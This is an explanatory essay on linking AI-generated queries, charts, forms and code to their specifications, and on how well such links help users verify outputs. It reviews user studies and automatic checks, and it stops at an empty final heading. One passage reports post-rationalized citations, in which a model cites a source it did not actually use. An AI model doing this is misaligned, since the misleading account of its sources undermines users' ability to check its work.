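# Tracing AI-generated outputs back to their inputs, and whether this lets users verify them

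## What it means to trace an AI output back to its input

Generative AI systems turn requests into outputs such as database queries, programs, web pages, charts and summaries of long documents. Tracing an output means recording which part of the request, or of the material supplied with it, each part of the output is based on. The hope is that people can use these connections to check the output piece by piece, without rereading all the input. An *artefact* is anything an AI system generates for use. The *specification* is the input that determines what the artefact should be or contain, such as a one-line question, a list of requirements or a set of medical notes to summarise. A *component* is a part of the artefact small enough to have its own source, such as a line of code or a phrase. A *trace link* is a recorded connection between a component and one or more elements of the specification.

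Suppose the owner of a tour boat asks an AI system for an online booking form and supplies four numbered requirements:

- R1: The customer picks a date and a departure time.
- R2: The customer leaves a name and a mobile number.
- R3: The customer can cancel up to 24 hours before departure.
- R4: A booking covers at most eight people.

The form that comes back looks finished. A table of the links between the two gives a different impression.

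| Requirement | Component of the form |
|---|---|
| R1: date and departure time | Calendar and list of departure times |
| R2: name and mobile number | Two text fields |
| R3: cancellation | None |
| R4: at most eight people | Party-size menu, running from 1 to 10 |
| None | Box, already ticked: "Text me special offers" |

Customers cannot cancel, and nobody asked for the offers box. A row without a gap also contains a mistake, since the menu runs to ten.

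### Two directions

Most people checking this form would start with its components, clicking on each one to look up the requirement behind it. They would find no requirement behind the offers box, so links from output to input expose additions. These links don't reveal that R3 is missing, because no component on the screen links to it. To find an omission, the owner has to start from the list of requirements and look for the component that meets each one, which only links from input to output make possible.

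The stored links can be identical in both cases, but the user works through a different list, so a tool that makes only the output clickable will hide omissions even when its records are complete. Working through the specification also requires that it be divided into parts, as four numbered requirements already are. If it is a rambling paragraph typed into a chat window, a person or program has to split it first, and a wish overlooked at that stage will never show up as missing.

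*Interlinking User Stories and GUI Prototyping* (Kolthoff, Kretzer et al., 2024) proposes a close real counterpart to the booking form. The tool is for designers who draft app screens from user stories, which are short statements of something a user wants to do. It would list, next to the draft, the stories that the screen implements and the ones it lacks, and on request it would highlight the components that belong to a story. A program converts the screen into a text outline with each component's displayed text, type and internal name. It then prompts a language model with the outline and one story to determine whether the screen implements that story. To find which components do so, it uses a further prompt in which every component has an identifier.

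*From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (Kolthoff, 2026) describes a test of the first step on 210 pairs of stories and screens. For half of the pairs, the researchers deleted the components that implemented the story, so the right answer was "not implemented". GPT-4, now an old model, answered correctly for 85.2% of the pairs. The published rates imply that it overlooked 19 of the 105 deleted features and reported 12 of the 105 intact ones as missing. A designer who trusted the list would have missed nearly one omission in five. The researchers removed every component of each deleted feature and did not test half-right components, such as a menu that runs to ten instead of eight.

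### Where the idea comes from

Software engineers kept tables like this long before generative AI, a practice called requirements traceability. Under a 1984 standard from the engineering body IEEE, quoted in Pinheiro's *Requirements Traceability*, a specification is traceable if the origin of each requirement is clear and later documents can easily refer to it. The usual definition today, from Gotel and Finkelstein's *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem* (1994), is that a requirement is traceable if people can document its whole history and follow it in both directions between its origins and the software in use. Gotel and Finkelstein also distinguish tracing before a requirement enters the specification, which connects it to the people and documents it came from, from tracing afterwards, which connects it to design, code and tests.

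The practice matters most where faulty software can injure people. Standards for cars (ISO 26262), medical devices (IEC 62304) and aircraft (DO-178C) require developers to trace every requirement to its implementation and to the evidence that verifies it (Schlathölter, 2026, *ReqToCode*). NASA's software rule *SWE-052* also requires links between requirements and hazards, so that engineers can see which pieces of software are safety-critical. NASA calls something with no requirement behind it, like the offers box, an "orphan". The project team must discuss each orphan and, if they keep it, add the missing requirement to the specification. All this takes labour, and in a survey of 55 practitioners that Schlathölter cites, 80% named cost as the main barrier to adopting traceability. Tables kept by hand also become outdated as the code changes.

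### Four ways to make a link

When an AI system generates the artefact, links can come about in several ways, and each has its own weak point.

A *link by construction* follows from how the artefact was built, or from a fixed rule for translating it. If the boat owner had used an ordinary program that turns each entry of a list into one form field, the fourth field would come from the fourth entry. Schlathölter's system brings some of this rigour to code. It generates a code element for every requirement, and programmers refer to that element in their own code. When a requirement is withdrawn and its element removed, any code that still refers to that element no longer compiles. The compiler therefore guarantees that the requirement exists, but it does not check that the code meets the requirement, and the programmer still chooses which requirement to refer to.

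A *declared link* is one the model writes while generating, such as a citation after a sentence or the label "R4" in a comment above the code for the menu. Declared links take almost no effort to produce, but they are also generated text, and a model can write the wrong number as fluently as the right one. Schlathölter points out that such labels in code are unverified strings, so nothing breaks when one is misspelled or when someone deletes the requirement it refers to.

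Kolthoff's method produces *recovered links* by matching the finished artefact to the specification. This works on any artefact, including one created without links. But the results are uncertain. A blank in the table may mean that the form lacks a feature or that the matching failed, and a person has to check which.

A *measured link* is estimated from the model's behaviour or internals. The simplest way to measure one is to delete R2 from the request, generate the form again and see what changes. The mobile-number field might disappear while the name field stays, even though R2 calls for the name field. Nearly every booking form has a name field, so a model may well add one unprompted.

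### Correct links and faithful links

*Link correctness* is whether the linked input supports or calls for the component, while *link faithfulness* is whether that input influenced the model when it produced the component. This distinction matters for every kind of link. In this example, the link from the name field to R2 is correct but unfaithful.

A link can also be faithful but incorrect. R2 mentions a mobile number, which may have led the model to add a box about text-message offers. If the box disappears whenever R2 is removed, a link from the box to R2 is faithful, but it is incorrect because R2 contains no request for advertising.

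Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, make the same distinction for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cite any document that contains that answer. The citation is correct and looks the same as one from a model that relied on the document. They call this post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) show that it occurs in practice in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. When they copied four words of a model's answer about a Batman film into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead.

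Terminology varies. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Under that definition, the link from the offers box to R2 has no name. Worledge, Shen and colleagues separate the two properties in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023), using "corroborative" for sources that support an output and "contributive" for training sources that influenced it. They note that methods for finding influential training data sometimes flag texts whose content has no bearing on the output, which is the offers-box case on a larger scale.

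Faithfulness often matters little to someone who only wants a working form. If the owner can read R2 and see that it asks for a name, they don't need to know what led the model to add the name field. Wallat and colleagues argue that in law or medicine the documents are complex enough that checking support is hard, so readers fall back on trusting that the system used what it cited. That seems right, but a document the model did use may still fail to support the statement. Faithfulness has a more practical use in repair, because someone who wants to remove the offers box by rewording the request needs to know which words led to it. A correct but unfaithful link would lead them to edit a sentence that had no effect on the box.

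### What a user has to do with a link

Even when a trace link is correct and faithful, somebody has to use it to verify the output. *Data Analysis in the Era of Generative AI* (Inala, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the experience of making a chart with an AI tool into specifying the intent, consuming the output, editing, iterating, verifying, and fitting the work into a larger analysis. Verifying is a single item on that list, but it takes at least five steps with trace links, which the party-size menu can illustrate.

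The owner first has to notice that the menu has a link and see some reason to follow it. This is hard because a wrong component rarely looks wrong. Inala and colleagues observe that users struggle to distinguish equally plausible charts based on different analyses unless the interface shows where the figures came from. In their example, a user wants to see the share of renewable electricity in the five countries with the highest carbon dioxide emissions. The sample data lack a 2020 emissions figure for the United States, so a chart that ranked countries by that year alone could omit the United States and still look correct.

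Next the owner has to open the link, read R4 and judge whether it supports the menu. R4 requires a party-size menu, but it allows up to eight people and this menu goes up to ten. A person in a hurry may see that both concern party size and accept the menu. Accepting a wrong AI output is called *over-reliance*, and a link can encourage it if users treat the presence of a source as proof. Pinheiro similarly pointed out that, in conventional software, a recorded link between a requirement and a test case does not guarantee that the test case tests the requirement.

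After spotting the mismatch, the owner must find the fault. The number ten may be in the menu, in a separate rule that checks bookings on the server, or in both, and a link from the visible menu to R4 does not show which. The final step is to fix it. If the owner asks the AI system to do this, the system may rewrite other parts of the form, and some of the old links may no longer be accurate.

Failures compound along this chain. If four in five users managed each step, given that they had managed the one before, only about one in three would get from noticing the link to repairing the form. We can therefore learn little about the other steps from a study of just one. If participants are shown a component beside its source and asked whether the two match, the experiment measures their judgement, but not whether they would have opened the link unprompted. A click log measures only whether users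 open the link, and a count of detected errors doesn't show whether users repaired them.

Studies of whole tools have the opposite weakness. Kolthoff's thesis includes a user study of a design plug-in that detected missing stories, matched stories to components and generated new components automatically. Participants with the plug-in completed more of the stories. Kolthoff concedes that the study cannot cleanly separate the effects of the three functions, and attributes most of the gain to automatic generation. The study is therefore weak evidence that linking stories to components helped.

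Tracing an output to its specification does not reveal errors in the specification itself. Suppose the owner has fixed the menu, added a cancellation page and deleted the offers box, so that every requirement has a matching component and vice versa. The form accepts parties of eight, as R4 requires, but the boat's licence allows only six passengers. A perfect link from the menu to R4 will confirm only that the menu meets R4. In the standard engineering terms, which Kolthoff uses, *verification* checks the product against the specification and *validation* checks it against what people actually need, so trace links between an artefact and its specification serve verification.

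Gotel and Finkelstein's study, which involved more than 100 practitioners, suggests that this gap is large. Most of the problems that people blamed on poor traceability came from the stretch before the specification, where requirements lose their connection to their origins. Yet *A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability* (2024) found 77 articles on that stretch over three decades, and describes it as far less studied than the links from requirements to code. A link from R4 to the licence would have exposed the boat owner's error, but the AI system never received the licence.

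## Database queries and charts generated from a plain-language question

Organisations keep much of their data in relational databases, which are sets of tables that refer to one another. To get an answer from one, somebody writes a query in a language called SQL. A query consists of clauses, each with its own job. This one finds the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to Honolulu:

```
SELECT MIN(price)
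FROM flight
WHERE origin = 'Los Angeles' AND destination = 'Honolulu'
```

FROM names the table, WHERE keeps only the rows that meet a condition, and SELECT specifies what to return, in this case the lowest price. Other clauses combine tables (JOIN), group rows (GROUP BY) or sort them (ORDER BY). Text-to-SQL systems generate such queries from plain-language questions. The question is the specification, the query is the artefact and the clauses are its components.

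A wrong query often runs without an error message. If the model leaves out the condition on the origin, the database returns the cheapest flight to Honolulu from anywhere, and nothing about that price looks wrong. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases "deceptive failures". Many people who use these systems cannot read SQL, so showing them the query is little help unless each clause is linked to something they can read.

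### Linking words, clauses and data

*DIY* (Narechania, Fourney and colleagues, 2021) lets users see how the words of the question map to the parts of the query. In the flight example, "cheapest" would map to MIN and "Honolulu" to the destination. If the system has picked the wrong column, the user can select another from a drop-down menu at that word. DIY also explains the query and shows a small, relevant sample of the database, so that users can redo the calculation by hand.

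DIY's original code is not public, so later researchers rebuilt it for their own experiments. At least one rebuilt version pairs words with parts of the query by similarity of meaning, so the pairs are recovered links. Such a mapping works best when each word has one counterpart in the query. "Most popular destination" has several, because the query must group the flights by destination, count each group, sort the counts and keep the top one. *Building Interactive Text-to-SQL Systems* (Koops, 2022) tested a simple form of word mapping that used matching colours for words in the question and columns in the answer. The colours improved performance only on queries that return several columns without calculating a value such as a total or an average. The result is consistent with this limit, since such questions tend to name their columns one by one.

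Matching words to a finished query also doesn't show which words the model relied on. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024) measured this for 200 questions by replacing words with similar ones and recording how one model's predictions changed. Two SQL experts marked the words they considered important. On average, the model's six most influential words included about half of those the experts marked, and the overlap was significantly smaller when the query was wrong. The overlap was about the same for every type of error, so a poor match can be a sign that the query is wrong but doesn't help locate the faulty clause.

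*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes STEPS, which starts from the query instead. A program splits the query into clauses and translates each one into a sentence by fixed rules. For example, SELECT becomes "Return" and ORDER BY becomes "Sort the records based on". The program then arranges the sentences in the order the database carries out the clauses. For the flight query, a user would read that the system takes the flight table, keeps the flights from Los Angeles to Honolulu and returns the lowest price.

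These links are made when the sentences are generated from the query, so a sentence cannot describe a condition that the query lacks. However, they connect each clause to its description, not to the question, so the user still has to compare the sentences with what they asked.

If a sentence is wrong, the user rewrites it. When the edit only replaces a name or value, or adds or removes a column, the program changes the clause directly. For more complicated edits, a neural model writes a new clause from the edited sentence and leaves the rest of the query unchanged. In tests, this model produced exactly the right clause 90.6% of the time, so repair brings back some of the uncertainty that the fixed rules had removed. In one failure, the sentence described all categories with a total therapy cost above 1,000, but the model wrote a condition on single rows instead of group totals.

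*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) reuses the editable sentences from STEPS and links them to the data. Hovering over a column name opens the right table and highlights that column. Clicking on a step shows the result up to that point, which the system gets by running a temporary query made of that step and all earlier ones. In the flight example, clicking the first step would list every flight, the second only those from Los Angeles to Honolulu, and the third a single price.

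Intermediate results can expose mistakes that aren't apparent from the sentences describing a query. SQLucid's first author, an expert user of the tool, worked through 100 tasks with it. For a question about French citizens, the author searched for the citizenship "French", but the database has "France". A sentence with that condition matches the question. The result after that step would presumably have been empty, but the author still got the task wrong.

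### The quarter that became January

Tian and colleagues illustrate SQLucid with Alice, an invented social scientist who doesn't know SQL. She asks which airport has the most flights to "the most popular destination in the first quarter of ...". The system generates one query to find the destination and another to find the airport, and explains each in five steps.

Alice hovers over "airport code" to see what the codes look like, and opens an intermediate result to check how the system merged two tables. Then she reaches a step that keeps only the records for January. The model has reduced the quarter to one month and ignored the year. She changes the step to cover January to March, adds another for 2022 and regenerates the query. After checking the steps and results again, she is convinced that the answer is right.

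The missing year is harder to spot than the January error because someone has to work through the request to notice it, as with the missing cancellation page in the booking form. SQLucid does not list the parts of the question, but listing them by hand reveals another gap.

| Part of the question | Query for the destination | Query for the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular destination | Groups by destination and keeps the largest group | Uses the destination found by the other query |
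| First quarter | January, which Alice changes to January–March | No condition |
| 2022 | No condition until Alice adds one | No condition |
| Airport with the most flights | Not needed here | Groups by airport code and keeps the largest group |

Even after the repair, the query for the airport has no date condition, so it counts flights to the chosen destination over the whole period in the database. That is correct if the dates in Alice's question apply only to how popular the destination is. If she also wants to count only the airport's flights from that quarter, which seems the more natural reading, the answer may still be wrong. Alice could notice this from the steps, because the query for the airport uses only the travel table and the months are in the flight table. In the paper, the scenario ends with Alice getting exactly what she needs.

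### Testing SQLucid with users

Thirty university students compared SQLucid with DIY and MISP. *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2019) describes MISP, which asks the user questions while a model builds a query. The model assigns a probability to each part of the query. If the probability falls below a set threshold, MISP asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the system should return information about a certain column. If the user answers no, the model must choose something else. On a set of simple queries, a simulated user who always answered correctly raised accuracy from 79.7% to 91.2%, with fewer than one question per query. But MISP will not ask about a mistake if the model gave it a probability above the threshold.

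Half of the students had never used SQL. Each student used all three tools in random order, and the researchers gave the tools the same visual style and underlying model. With each tool, students had ten minutes for eight tasks from Spider, a standard collection of questions with reference queries. The tasks included two from each of Spider's four difficulty levels. The table below shows the averages per student, with the last two rows calculated from the published figures.

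| | SQLucid | DIY | MISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 8 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Tasks correct, out of 8 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Correct, as a share of completed tasks | 85% | 67% | 56% |
| Correct, as a share of completed and skipped tasks | 81% | 56% | 36% |
| Correct, as a share of all 8 tasks | 70% | 43% | 20% |

Tian and colleagues write that SQLucid improved accuracy from 48% to 85%, but these figures have different denominators. The 48% is the share of "assigned tasks" in which the model's first query was right, while the 85% leaves out tasks that participants skipped or never reached. Over all eight tasks, participants got 70% right.

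Even 48% and 70% may not be comparable. The paper divides the assigned tasks into 48% with a correct first query, 47% with a wrong query that participants edited, and 5% that they rephrased or skipped. These add up to 100%, so they can't include the tasks participants never reached, about one per session. "Assigned" therefore probably means "attempted". If so, the fair comparison for SQLucid is between 48% before and about 81% after, which is still a large gain, while DIY's improvement shrinks to eight percentage points, from 48% to 56%. With MISP, the first query was right in 51% of tasks, but participants ended up with a correct answer in only 36%, so they must have skipped or spoiled some correct queries.

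The time limit affects all these figures. Participants had ten minutes for eight tasks, or 75 seconds each, and answering MISP's questions took so long that they completed only three. MISP's 20% therefore largely measures speed, and a longer session would probably have raised it. The completed-task figures are also biased, because people tend to skip the tasks they find hardest and skipped tasks don't count. This inflates the scores of tools that make people give up. Participants skipped 19% of tasks with MISP, 10% with DIY and 4% with SQLucid.

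The share of completed tasks that were correct is still the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to trust a finished answer. It implies that about one accepted answer in seven was wrong with SQLucid, and one in three with DIY. To judge whether the tools help people get more work done, it is better to compare them with no checking at all, which the study did not test. If about half of first queries were right, a participant who accepted every one unread could have finished all eight tasks with about four correct. Participants using DIY and MISP got fewer than that right within the time limit, and only those using SQLucid got more.

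Participants did slightly better with SQLucid than with DIY on easy tasks, averaging 1.6 correct out of two against 1.4, and much better on the hardest tasks, averaging 1.1 against 0.35. Participants who had never used SQL got 5.4 of the eight tasks right with SQLucid, close to the experts' 5.9. They also used the links heavily, hovering over names about ten times per task and opening three or four intermediate results. But a tutorial had just taught them to do this, and people at work might not.

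Participants rated their confidence in the final queries at an average of 6.42 out of 7 for SQLucid, 5.29 for DIY and 3.79 for MISP. The tools rank in the same order by accuracy. But participants gave only one rating per tool, at the end of the session, so the ratings don't show whether they felt less sure of the particular answers that were wrong. The 6.42 average is also very high, given that SQLucid users accepted about one wrong answer per session.

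A further study with eight people compared the full version of SQLucid with versions that lacked some of the links to the data.

| Version | Tasks completed, out of 8 | Correct, as a share of completed |
|---|---|---|
| Editable sentences only | 4.9 | 81.6% |
| With highlighted tables and columns | 5.5 | 83.1% |
| With intermediate results | 5.9 | 83.5% |
| With both | 6.4 | 84.3% |

The data links seem to have made people faster but hardly more accurate. A difference of under three percentage points among eight people is too small to rely on, although Tian and colleagues report it as statistically significant. People achieved most of the accuracy with the editable sentences alone.

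The earlier study of STEPS suggests the same. Its 24 participants, who had the sentences without SQLucid's links to the data, completed an average of 6.7 of eight tasks and got 86% of those right. These results are as good as those for full SQLucid, and they also cast doubt on the gain in speed. However, the two studies may not be independent. Their figures for DIY and MISP are almost identical, and both papers quote nearly the same remark from a participant labelled P12, so some people may have taken part in both.

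### Finding an error and repairing it

The rebuilt DIY also had inspectable steps, so these results do not cleanly compare such steps with word mapping. It split long queries into shorter ones, explained each and displayed its result on sample data. The tools differed more in how users could repair a query. With DIY, users could replace one name or value with another from a menu, while with STEPS and SQLucid they could rewrite, add or delete any step.

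A simulation in the STEPS paper isolates this difference. It replaced the user with a program that could detect every error by checking against the reference query. Accuracy rose from 57.6% with the underlying model alone to 64.7% with DIY's menus and 97.9% with STEPS. Even with perfect detection, the menus could repair only about one wrong query in six. The comparison somewhat favors STEPS, because the simulated user described each correction in a paraphrase of the system's own sentences, which resembled the text used to train the repair model. Real users are less predictable, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain all of it.

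Ning and colleagues had already found that better explanations did not lead to better repairs. They gave 26 people 45 minutes to fix wrong queries. For each query, participants could edit the SQL directly or use DIY, MISP, or SQLVis, which draws a query as a diagram of tables and columns. They repaired 55% of queries by editing directly, 56% with DIY, 60% with SQLVis and 53% with MISP. Neither these differences nor the overall differences in time were statistically significant.

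Most participants said that DIY helped them identify the faulty part of a query, but half did not find it useful for repairs. They complained that the menus could not add, delete or rearrange clauses and that they had little help checking their edits. One participant trusted neither their own changes nor the tool's suggestions. Another participant, using MISP, asked for a different column in the SELECT clause and found that the tool had also changed the JOIN clause.

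This evidence on finding errors is weaker than the evidence on repairing them, because it comes from questionnaires and interviews. Every query in the experiment was wrong, so the experiment could not measure how often people would accept a wrong query or break a correct one. The comparison between tools is also flawed, because when participants ignored the tool on offer and edited the SQL by hand, the researchers counted the task under plain editing. Experienced users did this about half the time, so the groups differed in more than the tool.

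Even so, it is a reason for caution about the SQLucid study, which had no condition where participants simply edited the query by hand. Nothing here shows that SQLucid is better than editing by hand for people who can write SQL, though people who can't write it don't have that option.

Before building XNLI, a system that generates charts from plain-language questions, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023) watched nine analysts use a prototype that gave no explanations. The analysts ran into 80 unexpected results. They found the cause of 48 and corrected 30. Some errors are especially hard to spot in a chart. If a user asks for the average budget of films within a certain range of ratings, the chart doesn't show the ratings, so the user can't tell from it whether the system filtered the films correctly.

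XNLI displays the columns it used, each filter or calculation, how many rows remain after each operation, and how it turned the result into a chart. In one example, a user asks for films that earned no less than $100 million, and the system mistakenly keeps those that earned less, cutting 709 films to 352. When the user hovers over this filter, XNLI highlights "less" and "100M" in the question. Unlike SQLucid, it therefore links parts of its output to the question itself. Its parser relies on keywords and grammar, so it can record which words triggered each filter, whereas large language models do not leave such a record.

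In the controlled study, 12 people reproduced target charts with XNLI and with a version that lacked its explanations. They got 96% of the charts right with XNLI and 81% with the other version, and the difference in time was not significant. Each person made only six charts with each version, so the gain is about one chart per person. The simpler version also lacked XNLI's editing controls and its hints for rewording a question, and Feng and colleagues concede that a stronger comparison system would have been better. Participants could see the target chart, so they knew at once when their own was wrong. The study therefore mainly tested whether people could diagnose and fix errors, and it provides little evidence about whether they would notice an error without being given the right answer.

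In recordings of the sessions, participants looked at the explanations for 84% of the charts that met their expectations and 83% of those that did not. This is somewhat encouraging, because they were apparently checking routinely and not only when a chart looked odd.

### What changes with newer models

The models in these user studies all date from before 2025, and some of their mistakes now seem dated. XNLI's parser, for example, took "high" in a question about high-earning films to be part of a film's title. The bigger change is that newer models get the first query right more often. If a model got nine queries in ten right, a user who accepted every query would do better than SQLucid's participants, who got 85% of the tasks they completed right. That figure therefore doesn't predict how users would do with current systems. Checking would still be worthwhile if users could find the one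 wrong query in ten without introducing errors into the others, but a study in which half of the queries were wrong cannot establish whether they can.

The translation rules are much less dated than the scores. They depend on the query, not on the model that wrote it, so they work just as well on a newer model's output. Their main weakness also remains, because they still produce no sentence for a condition that the model left out of the query. Tian and colleagues expect the same design to work for program code.

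Some recent work has a machine do the comparing. Alrashed and colleagues, who work at Google, tested three automatic checks with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- **Direct critique:** the model reads the question and the query and judges whether they match.
- **Round-trip critique:** one call to the model translates the query back into a question without seeing the original, and another compares the two questions.
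- **Synthetic execution:** the model invents a small database and the answer it expects, and the system runs the query on that database to see whether it returns the same answer.

Round-trip critique resembles what a SQLucid user does, except that a model translates the query and could make its own mistakes. Hiding the original question from the model prevents it from describing what the user wanted instead of what the query does.

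Direct critique accepted 78% of the wrong queries, round-trip critique 66%, and synthetic execution 60%. Requiring all three to accept a query caught 64% of wrong queries but also rejected 33% of correct ones. On BIRD, a collection of harder, business-like questions, 41% of the generated queries disagreed with the reference answers. If the same detection rates applied there, more than a quarter of the queries that passed all three checks would still be wrong. The combined checks also take over 90 seconds per query, longer than the 75 seconds SQLucid's participants had for each task.

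Many of the queries that the automatic checks accepted had a familiar error, either leaving out a column the user had asked for or setting looser conditions than the question did. Omissions are therefore hard for the automatic checks to catch too, and users would still have reason to compare the query with the question phrase by phrase.

Correcting errors in generated queries also remains harder than detecting them. *SQLens* (2025) combines several weak signals of error, then guides a language model through corrections step by step. Its F1 score, which measures how well it finds errors without raising false alarms, was 25.78% higher than that of the best method in which a model judges its own queries. But the share of queries that returned the right result rose by only 3% on average.

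Alice's phrase "in the first quarter of 2022" fits both readings, so checking the query alone cannot settle which one she meant, but asking her could. *Sphinteract* (Zhao, Deep and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that resolves ambiguous questions by interacting with the user, with reported accuracy gains of up to 42%.

The automatic checks also found errors in the answer keys. Alrashed and colleagues inspected 90 reference queries that synthetic execution had rejected and found that 63 were faulty or answered an ambiguous question. One was supposed to add up the acres burned in North Carolina but filtered for New York. Some of the faulty queries came from Spider, which supplied the tasks for the STEPS, SQLucid and Ning studies. Some participants in those studies may therefore have lost marks for correct answers, though this should have affected all the tools about equally.

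## Editable descriptions linked to generated code

SQL has only a handful of clause types, so a program can describe any of them with a short list of rules. Python and JavaScript are harder to cover because a single line can call any of thousands of library functions. To describe generated code in plain language, researchers have tried both limiting tools to the part of the language that rules can handle and having a model write the description, which risks mistakes. With either approach, the user can edit the description to change the code, as in STEPS and SQLucid.

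### One request through the loop

*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes an Excel add-in that answers requests about a spreadsheet by generating Python. The add-in hides the code and shows what it does as a list of plain-language steps, which the user can edit and resubmit. Liu and colleagues call this *grounded abstraction matching*. Abstraction matching means wording a request at a level of detail that the model can turn into the right code. The steps suggest such a wording to the user, and it is "grounded" because it comes from code the model generated for that user's request.

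In their example, an invented journalist called Sherry has a table of astronauts, with each one's total hours in space and a comma-separated list of missions. She asks the add-in to "calculate average mission length". Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, generates a line like this:

```
df['Mission Length'] = df['Space Flight (hr)'] / df['Missions'].str.count('STS')
```

The generated code counts an astronaut's missions by counting how often "STS" appears in the list. STS is the prefix for Space Shuttle flights, so the code misses all other missions. The add-in then displays two steps. The first is to add a column for the result, and the second is the calculation, "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count 'STS' from column Missions".

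Sherry has noticed empty cells in the new column, and she sees from the second step that the code divided by zero for astronauts with no shuttle flights. She rewrites the step to count the commas in the list and add one. The add-in joins the edited steps into a new request, Codex writes new code, and Sherry checks the new column and the new steps.

It was lucky that the empty cells showed something was wrong, because other errors are harder to see. Joseph Acaba, one of the astronauts in the table, spent 3,307 hours in space over two missions, only one of them on the shuttle. His correct average is 1,653.5 hours per mission, but the first version of the code would have divided by one and returned 3,307. That number looks fine in the table, and only the second step shows the error.

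A rule-based program, rather than a model, writes the steps. It analyses the Python, works out what type of value each part handles and fills in a template. It needs the types because the same notation can mean different things. Square brackets select a column when they follow a table, but a character when they follow a piece of text. The steps are therefore linked to the code by construction, as in STEPS. The user still has to compare the description with the request. For example, nothing in step 2 indicates that Sherry wanted every mission counted.

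Turning edited steps back into code is less reliable. STEPS could often change one clause and leave the rest of the query alone, whereas the add-in sends all the steps back to Codex as a new request. Liu and colleagues tested this by resubmitting the tool's own steps without editing them. The new code gave the same output as the old about 85% of the time, both for 126 test requests and for 191 requests from their user study. A user who corrects one step may therefore unknowingly change another, and has to reread the whole list to find out.

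### What the think-aloud study found

Liu and colleagues asked 24 people to solve three spreadsheet tasks while thinking aloud. Half used the add-in with its generated steps. The other half used a version that gave general advice on wording requests, such as breaking the task into steps and stating the expected type of output. This was a fairly demanding comparison because the advice came from established good practice.

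Everyone in both groups completed all three tasks. The group with generated steps took longer on average (33 minutes against 28) and needed more attempts, especially on the third task (4.5 against 2.4). None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were those in perceived workload or usability. But with 12 people per group and completion times that varied this much, the study could reliably have detected only a difference of about nine minutes or more, so the steps may still have slowed people down somewhat.

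The groups differed most clearly in how they recovered from a wrong answer. People who saw the steps recognised a partly correct result and built on it 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group. In the two longer tasks, they started over 3 times, compared with 10 in the other group. One task asked how many Super Bowls the city of New Orleans had won, and the code sometimes counted the games played in New Orleans instead, an error that couldn't be seen from the number alone. A participant with little programming experience saw "Host City" in the steps and immediately knew why the answer was wrong.

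Liu and colleagues report that the overall pattern of rewriting differed significantly between the groups. I would not put much weight on the significance test, because it compares counts of rewrites and each person contributed many, so a few people with strong habits could produce much of the difference.

Participants also said the steps increased their trust in the results. The study can't show whether that trust was justified. Everyone eventually got the right answer, in tables of 20 to 30 rows that they could check by eye, so there were no wrong final answers for anyone to accept.

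*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) examines whether a plain-language description of generated Python code would reveal its bugs. The description would have revealed 156 of 191 bugs in code from a DeepSeek model and 169 of 203 in code from an Opus model. These figures are an upper limit for human checking, since they assume an accurate description and a reader who notices everything in it. Nearly half of the bugs that a reader could judge this way came from details the prompt had left open, such as whether to drop certain records. Comparing the description with the prompt can't settle those details, because only the user knows the answer. Most of the bugs that the description would not have revealed involved technical details, such as the meaning of a library function's arguments, which a reader without programming knowledge can't assess.

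### Summaries written by a model

The assumption that descriptions are accurate is shaky when a model writes them. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, 2026) tested this by making a small change to a program and checking whether the model's summary changed accordingly. On 150 altered programs, GPT-4's summaries were accurate 49.3% of the time, and GPT-5.2's were accurate 85.3% of the time. The summaries often described what the algorithm was meant to do instead of what the altered code did. This kind of error is especially bad for verification, because users who compare the description with their request won't see where the code is wrong.

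Tang, Meininger and colleagues (2026) accept this risk so that NaturalEdit, their extension for the code editor VS Code, can cover ordinary programming. A developer selects some code and GPT-4.1 summarises it at three levels of detail, each as a paragraph or as bullet points. When the developer hovers over a phrase in the summary, the editor highlights the code it describes.

The model makes these links too. It receives the summary and the code with numbered lines, and returns each phrase paired with the matching fragments and their line numbers. They are recovered links, and line numbers alone would break as soon as somebody inserted a line further up. NaturalEdit therefore converts each line number into a position in the syntax tree, the nested structure of files, functions, loops and conditions that a parser extracts from code. For each link it stores two things:

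- the path from the top of the file to the code, with the type, name and position of every element on the way;
- the type and name of the smallest element enclosing the code, and a fingerprint of its contents.

After an edit, the extension looks for the element that best matches this record. Blank lines don't affect the match, and the extension can often find code that somebody has moved or renamed. If it finds no match, it marks the summary as outdated.

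This keeps a phrase attached to its code, but doesn't establish that the phrase still describes the code. Suppose a summary mentions users who joined over a year ago, and a developer manually changes the condition in the code to over a month. The condition is still in the same place in the tree, so the link may well survive even though the summary is now false. Tang and colleagues have not yet measured how reliably the links survive edits.

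To change the code, the developer types an instruction, and the model first proposes a change to the summary, with additions in green and deletions in red. In the paper's example, a developer called Grace has a function that returns the names and email addresses of certain users, and she asks for the results to be grouped by email domain. The model adds "grouped by email domain" to the summary, and Grace adds a detail about the output format. The model rewrites the code only after she approves the summary, using the old code and both versions of the summary. Grace then sees the changed lines of code and an updated summary with its changes marked.

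The approved summary thus serves as a more precise specification than the instruction, but it also loses information. On standard code-editing tests, editing through a summary lowered the success rate by 1.9% on average and by 9% at worst, mostly because summaries left out details such as boundary conditions. But when instructions were vague, results were slightly better with the summary than without it.

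### How developers used the links

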